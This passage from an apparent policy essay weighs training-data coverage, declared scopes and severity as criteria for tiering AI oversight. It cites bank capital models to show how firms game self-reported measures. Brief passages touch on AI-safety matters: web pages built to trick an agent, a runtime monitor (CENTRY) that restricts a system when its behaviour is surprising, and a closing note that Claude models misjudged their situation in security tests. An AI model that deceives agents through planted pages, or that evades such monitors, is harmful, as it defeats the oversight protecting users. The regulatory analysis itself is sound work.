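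This doesn't justify the distance measure, because a second unclear criterion doesn't help a firm that is unsure of its system's purpose. It would be better to replace the distance with a *declared scope*, a list of the conditions for which the provider offers the system. Providers already state conditions of use as part of a system's intended purpose, and the European Commission's draft asks them to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials. A maker of X-ray software could list the scanners, age groups and countries it has tested. A hospital, an inspector or a court could then check whether a particular scanner is on the list, without using statistics.

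Declared scopes also have weaknesses. Their wording can be ambiguous, and people could disagree about whether "the general adult population" includes women in late pregnancy. A scope also stays the same when the world changes, so a program can remain within it while the correct answers change. In an open environment, even a clear scope may exclude almost nothing. For example, "public web pages" includes a page that somebody wrote this morning to deceive the agent.

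The case for operating limits is the strongest, because users can follow a yes-or-no list at the moment of use. The case for reassessment triggers is also strong if the rule ties them to dated events, such as a first sale in a new country. If coverage helps set a tier, it should be based on facts that are fixed at the time of sale, such as which parts of the declared scope the provider has tested. A distance that changes from month to month is more useful for deciding when to reassess.

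### What firms would do with the criterion

Banking offers the closest evidence of what happens when regulators use a firm's own measurements to decide how strictly to treat it. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against a loan. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. A bank needed more capital for a loan if it estimated that the borrower was more likely to default. Regulators approved the models in stages, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital required for some of its loans but not others.

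*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of the probability of default for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's required capital. For a typical borrower, that cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The loans with the lower estimates did not turn out safer. Banks also charged higher interest on them overall, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

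How this happened matters for AI. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have lowered the numbers already on file. An auditor who looked only for altered figures would have found nothing. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They allow that other explanations are possible, and the reform may have had benefits they did not weigh, but the underestimates were largest where banks had the most to gain.

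AI developers could make similar choices if a small coverage gap earned them a lower oversight tier. A firm could declare a narrow use and let its customers ignore the limits. It could add 200 Romanian CVs to a million Dutch ones and report that its data cover Romania. It could also pick a weak classifier to make the distance between training and deployment data look small.

Gasiola and colleagues call this behaviour "risk hacking", and they show that even the word "probability" is ambiguous enough to allow it. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm in any one conversation. Over 10 million conversations a year, that comes to about 100 people harmed. A provider could truthfully report either figure, and the first sounds negligible. A provider could also collect as little data as possible, since a firm that has seen no failures can report a failure rate of zero.

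Regulators can turn that last incentive around by using a cautious upper estimate in place of the observed rate. Consider three imaginary firms:

| Tests run | Failures | Observed rate | Upper estimate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% |

The firm that tested most has the worst observed rate but the best upper estimate. A rule based on the upper estimate would therefore give firms a reason to test more. Someone other than the firm would still need to choose the test cases, because otherwise the firm could run 5,000 easy ones.

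Providers can also game intended purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines already guard against disclaimers that the marketing contradicts and, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, against firms that split a system into parts to escape the high-risk tier. Competitors and journalists can find public evidence of these tactics. A flattering coverage figure is much harder to check than an advertisement because the evidence is mostly in the developer's own files. Behn and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules may backfire when misbehaviour is hard to detect.

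Stricter thresholds alone would not solve this. *Rational blinders*, another paper on banks' internal models, argues that if regulators respond to over-optimistic models only by demanding more capital, more banks may adopt optimistic models to avoid the demand. Regulators can pay to make sure that banks use adequate models, but the cost grows with how finely the rules depend on those models. For AI, this favors two or three broad bands of coverage over a score from 0 to 100. It also helps if regulators watch how firms behave. Black and Baldwin's *Really responsive risk-based regulation* argues that regulators should respond to firms' conduct, attitudes and culture as well as their risk scores. If a provider's customers keep using its system outside the declared scope, the regulator learns something about the provider that no measure of distance from training would show.

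Gaming does the most damage when the gap determines a system's tier, because a provider that moves down a tier escapes many duties at once. It does less damage when the gap sets an operating limit, because a provider that declares a falsely narrow scope gives up sales outside it. This deterrent works only if regulators penalise providers that sell to customers they know will ignore the limit. Data duties within a tier are also less vulnerable to gaming if an outside body chooses the tests.

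### People missing from the data

A coverage rule would help by making developers disclose whom their data leave out. An average error rate can hide poor performance on those groups. If a program errs on 5 percent of most patients' scans but on 30 percent for a group that makes up 2 percent of patients, its overall error rate is 5.5 percent, which looks fine. Ebers notes that risk analysis often judges what is acceptable by looking at the average citizen, and that trade-offs across a whole society can dismiss even immense harm to individuals. With test results broken down by group, a clinic that mostly serves the neglected group could see that the error rate for its patients is well above 5.5 percent.

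The same rule could leave those patients with no system at all. If adding a small language or a rare condition to the declared scope moved a product into a higher tier, the cheapest response would be to leave that language or condition out. Ebers counts the lost benefits of not using AI as a harm in its own right, and here that harm would fall mostly on people who are missing from the data.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an idea of how much service a strict limit can remove. It tested software that classifies requests to a virtual assistant and declines when it isn't sure enough. In the original data, about 6 percent of requests were outside the assistant's tasks. When that share rose to 30 percent, only 75.3 percent of the software's answers were correct. Adjusting the software to the exact new mix brought accuracy back to 93.5 percent, but the software then answered only 45.5 percent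 of requests. Some of the refusals were right, since the assistant could not have handled those requests. In another test, the requests stayed the same but some of the correct answers changed. New labels then restored accuracy only by roughly halving the share of requests answered, and after a change twice as large, the software refused everything.

When a program refuses to read a scan, whether the patient is harmed depends on how soon a radiologist can read it. In a city hospital, that may be the same afternoon. In a rural clinic without a radiologist, the patient may wait three weeks, and a program that is wrong 10 percent of the time could be better than nothing. A limit based on coverage alone would treat the hospital and the clinic alike.

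Opening access and watching for trouble is also risky. In the same experiments, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5 percent change in the correct answers only 11.3 percent of the time, so patients at the rural clinic could get worse advice for a long time before anybody noticed.

Requiring proof of good results before a tool could assess a group of people could also disadvantage those whom institutions have always turned away. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired, so tests on past employees provide little evidence about the applicants it used to reject. Under such a rule, the employer could never get the proof it needed. In a supervised trial, it could hire some of these applicants on a person's judgement, record how they do, and add the results to the test.

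A requirement within a tier is the best option for fairness because it can make the provider report results by group and collect missing data by a set date while the product stays available. An operating limit is fair when a competent person promptly takes over the refused cases. A tier criterion poses the greatest risk to these groups because it gives firms a reason to exclude them, unless the tier also depends on whom the provider has left out.

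### Who pays, and who sees the data

Measuring a training gap requires access to training data, which developers regard as trade secrets and which may contain medical records or private messages. Even a summary can reveal confidential information. If a hospital reports that its data include three patients with a rare disease from a particular village, their neighbours may work out who they are.

EU authorities already have strong powers here. Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced inspections and full access to documentation, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. An examiner could therefore run a comparison on the developer's computers and take away only the result. But the right to see datasets covers high-risk systems. If coverage helped decide which systems are high-risk, an authority would need the data to find out whether it was entitled to see them. An authority can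 also evaluate systems that providers have classified as not high-risk, which would help in some cases, but it could hardly do this for every product on the market.

Sorting systems by severity first would also reduce the total cost of coverage assessments. Suppose there are 10,000 AI systems on a market, errors in 1,000 of them could do serious harm, and a proper coverage assessment costs €20,000. If coverage is a tier criterion for every system, all 10,000 providers must pay for an assessment before they know their tier, which comes to €200 million. If only the providers of the 1,000 high-severity systems have a duty to assess coverage, the total is €20 million.

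The burden would be heaviest for small firms. Gasiola and colleagues note that estimating a probability of harm can mean going through billions of records, running extensive simulations and tracing effects far downstream, which small and medium-sized companies can least afford. In German banking, compliance with the model-based approach was so expensive that only the largest banks adopted it, and they then increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the banks that did not. A coverage rule that rewarded expensive evidence with lighter duties could help the largest AI companies in the same way. They would not necessarily gain this advantage over firms with narrow products. A firm that sells one tool for one kind of scan may have only a few thousand training images and could describe them on two pages, while the developer of a general model could not describe its data properly even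 in a much longer document.

Regulators would need people who can tell a good coverage study from a bad one. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140, and only some of them work on safety or compliance. The office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year. The UK AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000 before shares. National authorities, which enforce most of the high-risk rules, face similar difficulties and compete with Brussels for the same people. An office that cannot recruit such experts would have to accept developers' figures, much as bank supervisors had to accept banks' figures.

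Relying on test coverage avoids much of this expense. An outside laboratory can test a product on 2,000 local cases without seeing the training records, and an inspector who is not a statistician can compare a declared scope with a list of tests. The cost objection is therefore strongest against a tier criterion based on training data and weakest against operating limits, since the provider has to write instructions for use anyway. It also matters less for duties and triggers that apply only where an error would be serious. A small hospital that buys such a system would still have to pay someone to collect the 2,000 cases and find the right answer to each, unless the rule made the seller pay.

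## How could coverage, openness and severity be combined in one scheme?

A scheme that uses several factors needs a rule for combining them. The same system can fall into different tiers depending on whether the scheme adds the scores, multiplies them or considers them in turn, so it helps to work out first how much a coverage gap adds to the harm.

### Errors inside and outside coverage

Suppose a system handles N cases a year, and a share q of them fall outside its coverage. It errs on a share a of the cases inside and a share b of the cases outside. Then

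errors = N[(1 − q)a + qb].

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each run 100,000 scans a year through the same program, which makes errors on 1 percent of scans inside its coverage and 10 percent of those outside it.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans outside coverage | 2% | 40% |
| Errors inside | 980 | 600 |
| Errors outside | 200 | 4,000 |
| Total errors | 1,180 | 4,600 |

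The program has the same purpose and autonomy at both hospitals, and a mistake is equally serious at either, but Hospital B has almost four times as many mistakes.

Writing the formula as N[a + q(b − a)] shows that a gap adds errors only if the program does worse outside its coverage. If b is also 1 percent, both hospitals have 1,000 errors. If the outside scans are easier and b is 0.5 percent, Hospital B has 800, fewer than Hospital A. A regulator who knows q but not b cannot tell which hospital has more errors.

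The hardest number to estimate is usually b, because testers have few cases from outside coverage. If a laboratory tests the program on 20 such cases and it gets 2 wrong, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 28 percent at 95 percent confidence. Total errors could then reach about 1,540 at Hospital A and 11,800 at Hospital B. Uncertainty about b matters more when more cases fall outside coverage, which is a reason to require more evidence as q grows.

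The number of errors still has to be multiplied by severity, the harm each error does. Suppose a film service also makes 4,600 errors, and each one wastes a €2 rental. The total loss is €9,200. If each error at Hospital A does €5,000 of harm, the total is €5.9 million, despite the much smaller gap. Errors outside coverage may also be more severe than those inside. If Hospital A's outside scans come mostly from accident victims, and each error on them does €50,000 of harm, those 200 errors do €10 million of harm and the other 980 do €4.9 million.

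### What existing proposals combine

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, combine risk factors by addition. They score 29 kinds of AI failure, from poisoned training data to drift after deployment, with

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. U combines likelihood and impact, C is the sensitivity of the people and field involved, G is the level of regulation, T is technical exposure, E is "environmental exposure", and R is the risk that remains after safeguards. Scores from 0.50 to 0.69 are moderate, and those from 0.70 to 0.84 are high.

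E measures reach, not coverage or openness, despite its name. It rises with public access, use across borders and use in sensitive fields. The default is 0.70 for a general-purpose assistant and 0.85 for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, even though people can type anything into the general-purpose one. E also has a small weight, so moving it from 0.6 to 0.9, its whole default range for general-purpose AI, changes the score by only 0.03. Coverage could affect T, which includes drift and poor generalisation, but T has the same small weight.

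Likelihood does not depend on coverage either. Muhammad and colleagues estimate it from how often each kind of failure appears in a public database of over 1,200 incidents, so drift would get the same likelihood at Hospitals A and B. With the default values, drift scores 0.617 for a general assistant and would score about 0.742 for a diagnostic assistant with the same likelihood and impact. Nearly half of that increase comes from C and G, which partly follow the EU AI Act's tiers. A regulator who used the score to set a tier would therefore be counting the existing tier as evidence for the new one.

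Another problem with adding the terms is that a failure with zero likelihood can still score above zero. The scorecard gives abuse of feedback loops a likelihood of zero but a total score of 0.438, whereas multiplying the terms would give a total of zero.

Muhammad and colleagues tested the scores by randomly varying the inputs around assumed values and recalculating. The median score for discriminatory outcomes was 0.769, compared with 0.770 originally. The simulation shows that small changes in the inputs barely move the score, but it doesn't test whether systems with higher scores fail more often.

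In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) start from expected harm, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its severity. They divide the risk among a system's data, hardware and model, and propose monitoring software that keeps a rating for each. The software predicts what the system will do and compares the prediction with what the system does. It updates the ratings after every interaction and restricts the system if a rating exceeds its budget.

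The paper's worked example, with invented numbers, is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It normally answers cautiously, and the monitor assigns a probability of only 4 percent to a confident, unsourced answer. When one appears, its "surprise" is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the alarm level of 2.5. The data rating is 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, so the monitor disables a poorly sourced reference and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

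Surprise measures departure from predicted behaviour, not from training data. Banerjee and Raju stress that a surprising action may be harmless and that a harmful action may not be surprising. If the scan program had missed the same kind of bleed at Hospital B since its first day, its misses would look normal. The ratings might still rise if investigators had previously traced similar behaviour to bad data. Coverage can also influence the starting rating for data, since Banerjee and Raju suggest considering how well a dataset represents the population and suits its intended use. But they give no formula for this, and the deployment environment affects the rating only indirectly.

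The paper proves mathematical guarantees for the method but does not test it experimentally, and the guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. Suppose an operator wants 95 percent confidence that all three risks will stay within budget for the next ten steps. If the operator divides the permitted 5 percent equally, the chance of a breach must be below 0.17 percent for each risk at each step. The operator would need about 1,800 independent steps without a breach to support a rate that low, and nobody can observe the underlying risks directly.

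*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) places agents in four tiers, from low to critical, according to the likely consequences of failure, instead of using a combined score. It lists open-endedness among five features that distinguish agents from earlier systems, but this feature does not affect the tier. Coverage matters later in the six-phase process, when developers must make the agent robust to distribution shift, and again when a change in the agent's model, tools or environment triggers a new evaluation.

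Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The agent is in the critical tier. Testers try it on rare conditions and bilingual conversations, and at first a doctor reviews every note. If a clinic started seeing many more bilingual patients, the agent would stay in the same tier but might need a new evaluation. Syed and colleagues say their framework has not been empirically validated. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) similarly recommends setting oversight by how much a decision relies on the model and how bad an error would be, then adjusting it as the context of use changes.

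Some scholars of law and computing would instead make openness part of the classification. They ask whether people know and understand a system's inputs, and whether people can foresee its effects. The two yes-or-no answers give four categories. A music generator has known inputs and foreseeable effects, so it needs the least oversight. A self-driving car has neither, so it needs the most. An X-ray reader has known inputs because radiologists understand the films and the range of possible films is fairly small.

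This proposal comes closest to using openness as a tier criterion, but it does not measure coverage, since an X-ray reader's inputs still count as "known" at a hospital with scanners it was not trained on. It also replaces severity with foreseeability. A dam controller with five sensors could flood a town, but because that failure is predictable, the controller could share a category with the music generator unless the regulator considered severity separately. The proposal supports its categories with examples rather than data on failures.

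### Three designs for using coverage

None of these proposals calculates q or b, so it is worth comparing three simple designs that would use them. In the *severity floor*, the harm an error could do sets a minimum tier, and poor coverage can only raise it. In the *evidence rule*, severity alone sets the tier, and coverage determines how much proof the provider owes within it. In the *operating limit*, the system may act only in conditions its provider has tested. All three use test coverage. The duties could work like this:

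| | Severity floor | Evidence rule | Operating limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the scope | The provider, before sale | The provider, and each buyer counts its own cases | The provider, and a buyer may narrow it |
| Who checks it | The regulator, from test records | An outside laboratory, on cases it chooses | Staff or software at each use, and inspectors read the logs |
| Unknown coverage | Counts as outside, so the tier may rise | Counts as untested until the provider supplies results | The system may not act |
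| Use drifts | The regulator reviews the tier after a dated event, such as a sale in a new country | The provider must test the new cases by a deadline | The system hands over until someone has tested the new conditions |

FDA's two axes, activity and consequence, could set the minimum tier for a medical device. Suppose the scan program falls in the middle of three tiers, and a regulator raises any system by one tier if more than 10 percent of its cases are outside coverage. Hospital A's program stays in the middle tier and Hospital B's moves to the top, which is the right order. But a hospital would have 1,810 errors at 9 percent and 1,990 at 11 percent, so a difference of only 180 errors would move its program up a whole tier. Hospital B, with 4,600 errors, would be in the same tier as the hospital with 1,990. SORA's table of ground and air risk has similar steps.

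A severity floor also goes wrong if "tested" means only that somebody ran a test. Suppose a laboratory tests the program on Hospital B's outside scans and confirms a 10 percent error rate. Those scans are now within test coverage, so q falls to zero and the tier drops, but the hospital still has 4,600 errors a year. The regulator would have to count as tested only those conditions in which the system had passed.

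An evidence rule avoids the sudden step. Suppose the middle tier allows errors on at most 2 percent of all cases, and testers already know that a is 1 percent. The highest acceptable error rate outside coverage is then

b = a + (0.02 − a)/q,

which is 51 percent at Hospital A and 3.5 percent at Hospital B. If a test allows no errors, 5 outside scans are enough to support the limit at Hospital A with 95 percent confidence, while Hospital B needs 85. A good program could easily fail the larger test. One that truly errs on 1 percent of outside scans would make at least one mistake in 85 more than half the time, so its maker should plan a bigger test that allows a few errors.

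The figure for Hospital A shows a serious fault in this rule, which would let the program be wrong about half the patients in an overlooked group as long as the group was small. The tier therefore needs a maximum error rate for each group as well as for the whole hospital.

An operating limit leaves the refused cases to someone else, so it reduces errors only if that person does better on them than the system would have. Suppose radiologists read the refused scans and err on 3 percent of them. Total errors fall to 1,040 at Hospital A and 1,800 at Hospital B, but Hospital B's radiologists have to read 40,000 scans without help from the program. If the program really errs on only 1 percent of the refused scans, the limit raises Hospital B's errors from 1,000 to 1,800.

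The number of errors also depends on how the hospital recognises outside cases. Scanner models are easy to check because the file records them. If the hospital has to rely on software to spot unfamiliar images, the software will miss many of them. At a miss rate of 60 percent, roughly what Li and colleagues found for confidence-based detectors, Hospital B would have 3,480 errors, even with no false alarms.

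Whichever design a regulator chooses, someone has to notice when use drifts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a process for hospitals in which senior clinicians and safety teams watch for clusters of overridden results, changes in alert rates, and new software or protocols. They hold reviews weekly or monthly, and after incidents, sudden changes in performance or system updates. They then consider whether the cause of a problem is drift, mismatched data, limits in the training data or something else, such as staff workload. Longer intervals between reviews allow more errors to accumulate. If Hospital A's share of outside scans jumped from 2 to 40 percent, the program would make about 285 extra errors in a month, compared with about 66 in a week.

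### A scan program, a film recommender and a web agent

The severity floor may have no effect on the scan program, because the EU AI Act would normally class it as high-risk already, and the only tier above that is a ban. The evidence rule works well because the task is narrow, the hospital can count its scanners and patients, and a laboratory can test the program on local scans. The operating limit gives a bad result at the rural clinic without a radiologist.

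The film recommender has the opposite problem, because every new release is outside its training data but a bad recommendation usually does little harm. With a severity floor, this gap in coverage would still raise the service's tier unless the regulator ignored coverage below some level of severity. An operating limit would be unreasonable, since the service could not recommend a new film until somebody had tested it on that film. The evidence rule works best for an ordinary service because it could require no evidence at the lowest tier. But all three designs depend on judging severity correctly. If the service opens a children's section, it could recommend a violent film to a six-year-old, which is a worse error than recommending a dull film to an adult. The regulator should then reconsider the minimum tier before it considers coverage.

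Openness matters most for the general web agent, because nobody can reliably estimate q without a list of the pages it will visit. If unknown coverage counts as outside, the severity floor raises every such agent by a tier, however carefully its developer has tested it. That might be a reasonable precaution for agents that can spend money or send messages, but it gives developers no incentive to test better.

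The evidence rule rewards testing, but it can make the results look more reassuring than they are. After 1,000 test purchases without a failure, a developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. That limit applies only to purchases like those tested. An attacker who finds one page design that tricks the agent can copy it onto thousands of sites, and the agent may then fail almost every time it visits one.

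An operating limit that allowed only tested pages would confine the agent to a few shops. This might suit a company that buys office supplies from three sellers, but it would defeat the purpose of a general agent. A limit on actions is more practical. If the user's bank limits payments to €50 per task, 100,000 tasks cannot lose more than €5 million in payments, whatever the values of q and b. The 4,600 errors in the earlier example could lose at most €230,000. A payment cap limits severity without requiring anyone to measure coverage. It doesn't stop the agent from leaking private messages, so those need their own limits. Something outside the agent also has to enforce the cap, because an agent can be wrong about where it is, as the Claude models were in their security tests.
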